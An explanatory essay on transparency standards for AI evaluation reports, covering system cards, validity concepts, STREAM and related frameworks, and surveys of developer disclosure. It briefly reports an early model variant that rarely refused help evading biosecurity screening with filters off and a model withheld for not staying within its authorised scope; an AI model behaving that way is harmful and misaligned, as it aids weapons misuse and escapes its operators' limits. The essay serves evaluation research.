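# What transparency standards for AI evaluation reporting can and cannot certify about evaluation quality

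## What does an AI evaluation report claim, and what would make the evaluation good?

When a company releases an AI model, it usually publishes a document that describes the model and the tests the company ran on it. Developers call these documents model cards, system cards or safety cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposes what the documents should disclose, calls them all model reports. The tests are called evaluations. In an evaluation, an evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, or puts it in a situation, and records what the model does.

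Evaluation reports have several kinds of readers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government AI institutes, lists policymakers, regulators, industry and individual consumers, who want to assess risks and compare systems. Some outsiders also read the reports closely on their own initiative. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes spending a weekend on the sixteen pages about biology in OpenAI's system card, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) went through the same document part by part in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Few of these readers could rerun the tests, so they have to decide how far to rely on the report.

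### From model cards to system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. At the time, some errors were coming to light only after companies had put their models to use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found, for example, that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The proposed card has nine sections, from model details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats, and its core is a set of results for separate groups of people. The sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs shows that the false discovery rate (the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong) was much higher for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

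Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers about 32,000 cards from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and finds that a card has a moderate effect on how often people download the model. Mitchell and colleagues had also hoped that people affected by a model would use its card, even to pursue remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than they suit the people affected.

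Reports on today's most capable models also support claims about risk. Many leading developers have promised to test regularly for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and McCaslin and colleagues note that developers cite the results to support claims about how risky a model is. The reports have grown longer as a result. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, has chapters on health advice, hallucination and obedience to restrictions before the chapter on severe risks, which starts on page 71. OpenAI amended the card on three dates in the month of its release. The table of contents in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published that November, lists the evaluations behind each decision about dangerous capabilities separately from "additional informational assessments", which makes it easier to see which results the company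 relied on.

### From answers to a release decision

Three kinds of evaluation supply most of the evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make the model misbehave. A human uplift study measures how much better people with the model do at a task than people with only the usual tools, such as internet search.

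It takes several inferences to get from a model's answers on a benchmark to a decision about releasing it. TroubleshootingBench, one of the tests in the Astra card, is a good example to trace them through. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates in biology to write down laboratory procedures they had used themselves. The scientists wrote three questions for each procedure, each introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed experiment that results. The model has to find and correct the mistake. After independent review, the set contained 52 procedures and 156 questions.

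Grading turns the answers into a score, and this step involves choices. Astra scored 48.44%. No whole number of correct answers out of 156 gives that percentage, so the score presumably averages several attempts or includes partial credit. Astra refused some questions because OpenAI trains its models to decline certain requests that could serve harmful ends. Counting every refusal as correct raises the score to 63.46%, which OpenAI treats as a cautious upper bound on what the model could do.

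A score becomes a claim about capability once we can compare it with something. Twelve independent experts took the same test, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. Astra scored higher, so the claim is roughly that it troubleshoots unpublished laboratory procedures better than most experts.

A score depends partly on which questions the test includes. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it might plausibly score from 74% to 89%, so a rival's score of 87% would not show that the rival is better. If all 156 TroubleshootingBench questions are treated as independent, a similar calculation gives Astra a range of about 41% to 56%, which excludes the threshold. But the benchmark asks three questions about each procedure. If a model tended to get all three right or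 all three wrong, the test would be closer to one with 52 independent questions, and the range would widen to about 35% to 62%, just enough to include the threshold. The refusal-adjusted score stays clear of the threshold in both cases, but it assumes that Astra would have answered every refused question correctly.

The next step is from capability to risk. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe harms, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI hypothesizes that a main obstacle for novices is laboratory skill, especially the tacit, unwritten kind, so it set four tests of that skill side by side.

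| Test | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (published procedures) | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

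Three of the four results are above their thresholds, but the tacit-knowledge result is above its threshold only after adjustment for refusals. OpenAI suspects that this test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated or nearly saturated, meaning that strong models now score too high for the tests to tell them apart. The company concluded from this mixed evidence that it should treat Astra as High as a precaution, and added that uplift studies in real laboratories might still change that conclusion.

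The release decision comes last and draws on more than the scores. OpenAI kept the High safeguards in place and released Astra. It had also applied the High safeguards to an earlier product, while stating in its *ChatGPT agent* card that it had no definitive evidence that the model needed them. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope.

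Developers sometimes change a product because of a test result. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) presents findings from about three weeks of access to the model before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening when OpenAI's external filters were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request.

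### What makes an evaluation good

Evaluators have terms for the ways these inferences can fail, many of them from psychology and statistics. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines several of them. A laboratory-troubleshooting test can illustrate all the terms.

The construct is the capability or behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. For TroubleshootingBench, it is skill at finding and fixing faults in real laboratory work. Construct validity is the degree to which the test measures that construct. Short written answers might instead reward wide reading, so a model could score well with little of the practical judgement the test is meant to measure.

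Internal validity is the degree to which a result reflects the model and not errors in the test or in how someone ran it. If the grader accepted only the question-writer's own remedy, it would mark other good remedies wrong, and the score would understate the model's ability. External validity is the degree to which the result holds outside the test. A model that does well when a scientist with a doctorate describes a failed experiment clearly and includes the relevant details may do badly when a novice leaves out the one detail that reveals the fault.

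Reproducibility means that other people can rerun the evaluation and get the same result. OpenAI drew TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not online so that the material would not appear in a model's training data. An outside laboratory can repeat the test only if it has the questions.

Elicitation covers everything an evaluator does to bring out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. A model that declines to answer a third of the troubleshooting questions may still know the answers. OpenAI reports results from a "helpful-only" version of the model for its tests of more advanced biological skills.

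Finally, a baseline is a comparison score, often from people, that helps readers interpret the model's score. Without the twelve experts' scores, readers couldn't tell whether 48% on TroubleshootingBench is impressive. But with only twelve experts, the 80th percentile lies close to the third-best score, so choosing two or three different experts could have moved the threshold by several points.

### Four claims that a reader might rely on

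A reader who trusts a model report may be trusting any of four things: that the report is complete, that it is true, that the evaluation was sound, and that the conclusion is supported. Certifying one of these claims means giving outsiders good grounds to rely on it without repeating the work. Each claim requires different grounds, and the difficulty of getting them also varies.

A report is complete if it discloses everything a given standard requires. A careful reader can certify this by checking the report against a list of required items, such as the number of questions, the model version and the size of the expert sample. McCaslin and colleagues state explicitly that their standard addresses the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluations or of the risk interpretations.

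A complete report can be false. On September 3, the Astra card included results for HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. On September 22, OpenAI replaced Astra's values in the main text because it had run the evaluation with a misconfiguration. A reader checking only whether the card reported HealthBench results would have ticked that item on both days. The error could also be called a failure of soundness, since it arose in running the test, but it was a failure of truth too, because the card presented the figures as results of the test it described. OpenAI corrected its mistake in public, which a company that meant to deceive would be unlikely to do. McCaslin and colleagues mention a deliberate case, in which Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data and testing for its diesel cars.

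Certifying that a report is true therefore requires evidence from outside it, such as the logs of the test runs or a statement from an independent party that has seen them. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, they acknowledged that its accuracy relies on the integrity of whoever creates it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results.

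An evaluation can be reported accurately and still be unsound, because it may not measure what it should. In a test it has since retired, OpenAI asked models to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, and it scored the designs using the predictions of another AI model, BPNet. Astra beat a freely available design program in 11.27% of cases. Even if that figure is correct, it may show only how well Astra's designs score under BPNet, whose predictions contain mistakes. Certifying that an evaluation is sound requires people who know the subject and can inspect the questions, the grading and the model's transcripts.

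The conclusion is supported if it follows from the evidence, and even a sound test may not provide enough evidence here. A flawless TroubleshootingBench would show that Astra can correct written descriptions of failed experiments, but not that a novice with Astra could carry out the experiments. That further conclusion depends on the hypothesis about what holds novices back. OpenAI claims only that precaution is warranted, so this objection does not undermine its conclusion.

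Conclusions that a model falls below a danger threshold are harder to support. Anthropic had teams of experts work on biological problems with its model Claude Mythos 5.2, and decided that the model did not reach the second of its biology thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes the results. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no submission to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agrees with Anthropic's decision but says readers need to know what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that, readers who accept every figure still can't check whether the figures justify the decision. To certify that a conclusion is supported, a reviewer needs a stated rule for interpreting the results, preferably one the developer fixed before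 seeing them, and needs to examine any other evidence the conclusion relies on.

A good evaluation can also have an incomplete report. A developer may carefully test a model's weapons-related knowledge but publish little about the test because the questions themselves would help an attacker. The report would score low on completeness, but a reader could not infer from that score that the test was poor.

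## What do the reporting standards ask for?

Since 2025 several groups have tried to specify what an evaluation report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025 for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities that could help someone build a weapon. It grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of the authors, had developed for analysing developers' reports. The three lead authors each extended the checklist separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They call it version 1 and expect to change it as the science of evaluation matures. Red-teaming and human uplift studies need further items, and the paper offers only preliminary advice for uplift studies.

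### What STREAM covers

STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. Three of the criteria concern the threat. A report must name the kind of person who might misuse the model, the route that person might take, and the model ability that would help. It must also explain what a high or low score would show, and include at least one question with an answer, blacking out sensitive parts if necessary.

Nine criteria cover how the test is built and graded. The report should give the number of questions (for example, OpenAI reports 156 for TroubleshootingBench), the format of the answers, and the origin of the answer key. If people graded the answers, it should state their qualifications, whether they knew which answers came from the model, and how far they agreed with one another. If another AI model did the grading, the report should name that model, show an example of its instructions, and state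 whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts. These details matter because researchers have found that automated graders favour models from their own family, and because grading against a rigid answer key can reject a correct answer given in different units.

The three criteria on elicitation cover the exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and computing budget. A test with the safeguards on can fail to show what the model would do for someone who bypassed them. McCaslin and colleagues would like developers to test with and without safeguards, partly because the results can be surprising. On two biological and chemical tests, an earlier OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards than without them.

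Three more criteria cover the results. The report should give the mean or maximum score, a measure of uncertainty with the number of runs, and any results from other conditions, such as runs with extra tools. The maximum can matter more than the mean in this field, since a single usable answer about a weapon could do great harm.

The category on baselines has five criteria. A report that compares the model with people has to state how many people took the test, how the evaluator recruited them, what they scored, and how much time, help and motivation they had. Poorly motivated experts would set a low baseline and make the model look more dangerous than it is. A report with no human comparison has to explain why and offer another reference point, such as an earlier model's score. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier models can hide a gradual rise in capability. If each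 new model is only slightly better than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, even when the model's capability has reached an alarming level.

The last five criteria concern interpretation, and a developer can meet them once for all its tests. They cover the developer's overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, a forecast for the following three to six months, how long safety teams had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

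A typical test can't meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to certain kinds of test. Three are for human graders, three for automated graders, three for tests with a human baseline and two for tests without one. A test with open-ended answers and one type of grader has 23 criteria to meet if it has a human baseline and 22 if it doesn't. A multiple-choice test needs no grader, so it has 20 with a baseline and 19 without. McCaslin and colleagues write that a report must meet all 28 to give enough information for independent scrutiny, but presumably they mean all that apply.

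### How the scoring works

Each criterion has a minimum and a further list of items for full credit. A report gets 1 point for the minimum plus all or most of the further list, half a point for the minimum alone, and 0 if it doesn't meet the minimum. The half point is meant to recognise developers who make an honest but incomplete effort.

Extra detail can't make up for a missing minimum. For the criterion on uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A developer that reports running the test ten times but gives no such measure scores 0.

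STREAM grades only the reporting, so for some criteria a developer can earn the same credit for explaining why it skipped a step as for doing it. A developer that never checked its automated grader against anything can get the full point by disclosing this and briefly explaining why. The same applies to a developer that ran the test under only one set of conditions.

Other items apply only "where applicable", such as any problems that arose while people took the baseline test. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, an outside grader usually can't tell whether there were any, so a developer that leaves them out may not be marked down.

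Graders look only at the developer's report. If a benchmark's original paper gives scores for human experts but the report omits them, the developer gets no credit for a baseline. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find all the evidence in one place so they don't miss anything important.

McCaslin and colleagues set four goals before they began drafting, and these explain much of the design. They wanted a standard that developers could meet only through informative reporting, so they replaced vague questions about how a developer built its test with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key. They also didn't want safety teams to do much more work than a rigorous evaluation already requires. When they wrote sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and they supply a three-page template. To avoid forcing developers to disclose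 dangerous or proprietary details, they let a developer withhold them without penalty if an independent party receives them and provides an attestation.

The remaining goal was for different graders to give similar grades. Five people tested a late draft on two recent model reports, and McCaslin and colleagues clarified the wording in response. The trial was small, and phrases such as "all or most" still leave graders some discretion.

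### A worked example: the 60% threshold

The criterion on thresholds shows how much a single item can involve. A rule-out threshold is a score below which the evaluator concludes that a dangerous capability is absent. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Their hypothetical developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, and a score of 60% or more as minor evidence that it has the skill and a reason for further testing.

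The 60% figure is the average novice score on the test, the novices here being science undergraduates. The developer argues that the test is much easier than helping with real laboratory work. If so, a model with expert-level skill should do at least as well as the undergraduates, and one that does worse lacks that skill. A high score shows much less, because a model might pick the right options and still give poor help with laboratory work.

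A report would get half a point for stating that a score on this test could be strong evidence that the capability is absent. For the full point, it also has to give the 60% threshold, justify it briefly, and state whether the developer chose it before or after running the test. The imaginary developer registered its threshold with an outside party in advance, so readers needn't worry that it changed it after seeing the score. A developer can also get the full point just by stating that a test is not a significant part of its risk assessment.

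The sample text also states a weakness: about 30% of the questions concern techniques that most misuse would probably not involve. A reader can use that figure to test the threshold. Suppose that every question has four options, and that a model answers 70% of the relevant questions correctly but only guesses at the rest. Its overall score would be about 56.5%, and the developer would rule the capability out even though the model did considerably better on the relevant questions. Whether 70% on those questions is worrying depends on how the undergraduates scored on them, which the sample text doesn't include.

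Information reported under other criteria also affects this argument. A score of 57% on a test of 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true score could be on the other side of the threshold. A low score rules out very little if the model refused many of the questions or the evaluator used poor prompts.

The threshold applies to one test. A separate criterion requires the developer to state what evidence would have changed its overall conclusion. In the example for that criterion, the developer has told the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it will raise the model's risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include a score above the expert average on two or more benchmarks and an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices. A rule like this would have addressed thezvi's complaint about Anthropic's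 biology threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Documenting the auditor, the test and the score

STREAM's criteria are mostly about the test and the model. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the people who carry out the evaluation. It warns that even a technically rigorous evaluation can mislead readers who know nothing of its context. It proposes a card, based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts, with six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Under every heading, the auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limits of their findings. The card can be a section of a system card or a separate document.

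An audit card for SecureBio's three weeks of testing GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, would state who paid for the work, why OpenAI chose SecureBio, how much computing the testers had, and when the safeguards were on or off. These facts help a reader judge how thorough the testers could be and whether they had any reason to be lenient with the developer. The card would also state what would make the findings out of date, such as substantial further training of the model. This kind of disclosure is rarely required. Staufer and colleagues checked 21 laws, company policies and other governance documents, and only two called for reports to describe auditors' access and resources.

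The card is less specific about method than STREAM, and Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to the existing guidance for each type of evaluation. The card itself has no score, but they rated 20 published reports from 0 to 2 on each heading and principle, judging only how thoroughly the report covered it. A report that disclosed that nobody had reviewed the work, and explained why, would get the full 2.

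In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta (2025) describe the test separately from any model, so any number of model reports can refer to the same factsheet. The factsheet has 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, about who made the test and why, what it measures, what data it uses, how the scoring works, and what evidence there is that it is valid and reliable. In their sample factsheet for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they warn that the test cases are public, so a model may have been trained on them, and that the prompt's format can change performance by 10%.

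*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter document, a card that the developer fills in for each model at release. The card lists the languages and types of input that the developer tested, then each benchmark with the ability it is supposed to measure, the metric and the score. To keep the card easy to write, it covers whatever tests the developer has run and prescribes none. One column is for scores obtained without worked examples in the prompt, which gives readers a common basis for comparing models. In the sample card for OLMo 2, a small open model, six of the nine capability benchmarks have no score in that column. Readers can easily see these gaps, but the card has no columns for uncertainty or human baselines, which they would need to interpret the reported scores.

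Someone has to fill in each of these documents. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, doubt that developers would widely adopt another form, because it would duplicate work they already do for system cards. Their June 2026 system, which is separate from the similarly named EvalCards, assembles a record automatically from a shared database of test runs, public catalogues of models, and benchmark descriptions that a language model extracts from papers and code repositories.

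Every score in the system is identified by five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, the family is MATH, a group of related mathematics tests. The composite is a collection of benchmarks published by the firm Artificial Analysis. The benchmark is MATH-500, the split is its advanced mathematics section, and the metric is accuracy. Someone who finds a different score for GPT-5 "on MATH" can then check whether it is based on the same questions and scoring rule.

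The software also computes four signals for readers:

- **Reproducibility:** a list of missing settings that someone would need to rerun the test. These include the limit on the length of answers and the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in them.
- **Completeness:** a score from 0 to 1 for how many of 28 documentation fields have content. The fields are separate from STREAM's 28 criteria.
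- **Provenance:** whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, together with known risks of the benchmark.
- **Comparability:** a warning when scores for the same model and test differ by more than 5% between setups or between organisations.

Ghosh and colleagues do not assign letter grades or set a pass mark. Their software can use only what its sources contain, so a missing temperature might mean that the developer never published it, or only that nobody entered it in the database. The 5% limit is the same for every test, although chance differences are larger on short tests than on long ones. An automatic system largely cannot check decisions that leave little public trace, such as a plan made before the run, so Ghosh and colleagues leave these to preregistration, in which evaluators record their plans in advance. STREAM requires the developer to state in the report when it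 chose its threshold.

### The draft guidance from NIST

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. The guidance, which NIST introduces in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers automated benchmarks in three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It is broader than STREAM because the first two parts concern the conduct of the evaluation. In a comment, Princeton University describes the first two practices as defining clear objectives and then choosing benchmarks that meet them. It argues that accuracy isn't enough as an objective and that evaluators should also measure reliability.

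NIST released the document as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's website still listed it as a draft in June, but in July the government institutes' *Best Practice* guide, NAAIMES (2026), referred evaluators to it for questions about testing AI agents, such as how to configure the closed environment an agent works in. The guide itself does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results.

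| Framework | Proposed by | What it covers | Who fills it in | Does it score reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM v1 | McCaslin and colleagues | Chemical and biological benchmark tests, and the developer's conclusions from them | The developer, with outside evaluators for the parts they know best | Yes: 1, 0.5 or 0 per criterion |
| Audit Cards | Staufer and colleagues | The auditors, their access and independence, and the scope, method and review of their work | The auditor | Not on the card; 0 to 2 in a survey of reports |
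| Eval Factsheets | Bordes and colleagues | The test itself | Usually the test's creator | No |
| EvalCards | Dhar and colleagues | One model's results, benchmark by benchmark | The developer, at release | No |
| Evaluation Cards | Ghosh and colleagues | Published scores, with the benchmark and settings behind them | Software, from existing data | A completeness score and warnings, but no grades |
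| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | NIST | Choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks | Guidance for evaluators' technical staff | No |

A developer could use several of these frameworks together, but they differ on where information should go. Bordes and colleagues want one factsheet that many reports can cite, which avoids copying and lets the people who know a test best describe it. Under STREAM, a developer that only cited the factsheet would get no credit for its contents. A good argument for STREAM's rule is that developers change tests. The research organisation FutureHouse wrote ProtocolQA as a multiple-choice test, and OpenAI made it open-ended to make it harder and more realistic. A factsheet for the original would give the wrong answer format, and any human scores it included could mislead readers of OpenAI's results. A sensible compromise would be to cite the factsheet, repeat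 the items STREAM requires, and describe any changes to the test.

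## How fully do developers report their evaluations?

Several research groups have checked what developers publish about their tests. They used different lists of requirements and different sets of reports, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the main gap they all found is that reports usually leave out the details an outsider would need to repeat a test.

### Three reports graded against STREAM

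*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) provides the closest look at individual tests. It grades three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models at the time. These reports were among the most detailed then available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison. The results therefore probably make reporting across the industry look more complete than it was. They also can't show whether STREAM changed anything, because all three reports predate it.

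For every chemical or biological benchmark in each report, the graders rated each applicable criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. They applied the criteria on interpretation once per report. For each criterion, they took the best rating that any test in any report had earned. They count 23 criteria instead of 28, presumably because some of the 28 are alternatives. The best rating was "satisfied" for 8 criteria, "partially satisfied" for another 8, and "not satisfied" for the remaining 7.

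This tally combines the best parts of three reports, none of which covered any single test as fully. The o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. The highest count for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report.

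The companies also differed in what they left out. All three used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its results, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not, but it omitted the human scores that both of them included. Each company could have improved its report by adding what the others reported. Some of the missing facts, such as the number of questions, were in the benchmarks' original papers.

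The seven criteria that no report met include giving an example question from a test, describing elicitation in full, and stating concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest why a developer might leave out each of these. An example question could reveal something dangerous or end up in training data. Elicitation details could help attackers or competitors. A company that weighs all its evidence together may find it hard to specify in advance which results would change its conclusion.

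They think developers can get around each problem. STREAM already allows redacted examples and attestations for withheld details, and publishing one question risks much less contamination than publishing the whole test. A company can also say which results would indicate higher risk without committing to act on them.

Naming such results should take fairly little effort, since companies already have much of the information. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark in the Claude Opus 4 report, but did not explain how they would combine. thezvi complained about the same omission with the much newer Claude Mythos 5.2.

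Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, and later reports may well score higher. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives the number of questions in TroubleshootingBench, the size of the expert sample and the effect of refusals on the score. The 2025 tallies are most useful as a baseline for measuring changes like these.

### Settings missing from published results

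Ghosh and colleagues examined far more results in much less depth. Their database covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results (the paper's abstract gives 101,843 and its body 101,955). Their software grouped these results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each combination came with the settings needed to rerun the test.

For an ordinary benchmark, only two settings were required, the temperature and the limit on answer length. For tests of agents, in which a model works through a task over many steps, the harness, the evaluation plan and the run limits were also required. At least one required setting was missing in 96.5% of all combinations. The length limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and the run limits were always missing.

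Developers' results were less fully documented than third parties' results. For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the database had results from both the developer and a third party. The developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic settings on average, and the third parties' entries 16.6%. Because both groups reported on the same models and benchmarks, the gap can't be due to developers choosing tests that are harder to document. The sample is small, though, since 98.2% of all pairs had results from only one party. Part of the gap may come from how results reach the database. Some come from evaluation software, which is likely to log the settings, and others from leaderboards, which often show little more than a score. If third parties' results come from software more often, they would look better documented even if developers were equally willing to share.

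The benchmark descriptions were also sparse. The median benchmark had three of the 28 documentation fields completed, or 10.7%. Every benchmark had a score and a score type, but none had a link to a preregistered plan.

This median probably overstates the problem. Ghosh and colleagues could match only 211 of the 635 benchmarks to a card describing how the benchmark was built and what it is for. The median benchmark was almost certainly among the two-thirds without a card, so its score would be low however thorough its original paper was. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform using the same sources. That is a fair claim about those sources, but they don't contain everything that benchmark creators have published.

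The figure for missing settings depends on the database too, but it is more credible because Reed and colleagues read the reports directly and also found that none fully described elicitation.

### Transparency indices

Two regular surveys rank companies on their openness or safety practices, and both include some questions about evaluation. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering everything from training data to rules for users. They assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, so the index overlaps with the reports graded against STREAM. These are the results that bear most directly on evaluation:

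| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning them | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the tests | 0 |
| Results of pre-release risk evaluations, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning them | 1 |
| The outside parties it contracts to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
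| Code and prompts for rerunning them | 0 |
| The thresholds at which it considers a risk too high | 7 |

Companies were much more willing to publish results on their models' capabilities than on their risks. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability scores help to sell a model, while published risk results could increase a company's liability if customers are harmed. The zero for overlap with training data is a particular problem for readers of capability scores. Overlap can raise a score without any gain in ability, and outsiders can rarely measure it because most companies keep their training data private.

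A company's score can depend on the exact wording of an indicator. Google is not among the four companies with a point for risk evaluations, even though the Gemini 2.5 Pro report contains results for six chemical and biological tests. This may be because the indicator counts only results that a company publishes at the time of release.

IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, and was the only company to make its risk evaluations reproducible. So a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and still do business. But IBM's Granite models are openly available and aimed at businesses, and IBM presumably has less reason than a frontier company to worry about competitors or attackers.

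The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, but much of the fall could come from changes in method. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues made several of the others stricter. Every company in the index submitted its own report in 2024, but six did not in 2025, so the researchers had to gather those companies' information themselves.

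The more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers material available up to 3 June 2026. For this index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on safety in six areas. One area, risk assessment, has six indicators, including how openly a company describes its elicitation for dangerous-capability tests.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed because they offered little or nothing to assess. The Future of Life Institute's indicator sheet on earlier models lists no tests of DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research or scheming. Meta said it tested Llama 4 for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it disclosed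 no method.

The Future of Life Institute credits the three leaders with documenting their elicitation, including their use of helpful-only models. Reports may still not have improved since Reed and colleagues found no full account of elicitation in any they reviewed. STREAM lists specific details to report, and a report could satisfy the institute's reviewers while leaving out many of them.

The index's grades depend on what companies do as well as what they disclose, so a company could describe its tests perfectly and still get a poor grade. The reviewers marked companies down because none had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index, and because almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. Disclosure can also draw criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how external testing related to its internal use of a model. It said that some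 external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute lists this as a weakness.

### How reliable the grades are

In each of these surveys, someone has to decide what counts as adequate disclosure. Reed and colleagues tried to limit the effect of individual judgement. For most tests, two analysts independently compared the report with each criterion, noted the relevant passages and wrote a short rationale. All three authors then discussed the ratings, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for objections and considered the replies before finalising the ratings.

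The procedure was less thorough for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which only one analyst graded before the group discussion. The paper doesn't state how often the analysts initially agreed. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion was meant to capture. That probably made their grading more consistent than newcomers' would be, so the exercise is little evidence of whether newcomers could apply the standard and get the same result. Reed and colleagues think reasonable people using the same scoring guide could disagree with some of their ratings.

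Two assessments of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reporting appear to disagree. Reed and colleagues found that the model's report compared its scores on chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. The Future of Life Institute's sheet lists human and expert baselines for the chemical and biological tests in the same model's card. The two groups may have read different versions of the card. If they read the same one, they disagreed on the basic question of whether it contained human scores.

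Wan and colleagues do report how often their scorers agreed. Two people independently scored each of the 13 companies on 100 indicators, and they agreed 89.4% of the time, up from about 85% in the two earlier editions. The average company had about 31 points at this stage, and two scorers awarding that many at random would agree about 57% of the time. The actual scorers did far better than that, but they still disagreed on about 11 indicators per company. STREAM has three possible ratings instead of two, so agreement on it would probably be lower.

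Searching for the information also introduced errors. For the six companies that submitted no report, Wan and colleagues searched public documents themselves and also ran an AI agent on the same task. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, while the researchers did better on 8. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so people had to check everything it found. An index that relied on a single human search would probably give some companies too little credit.

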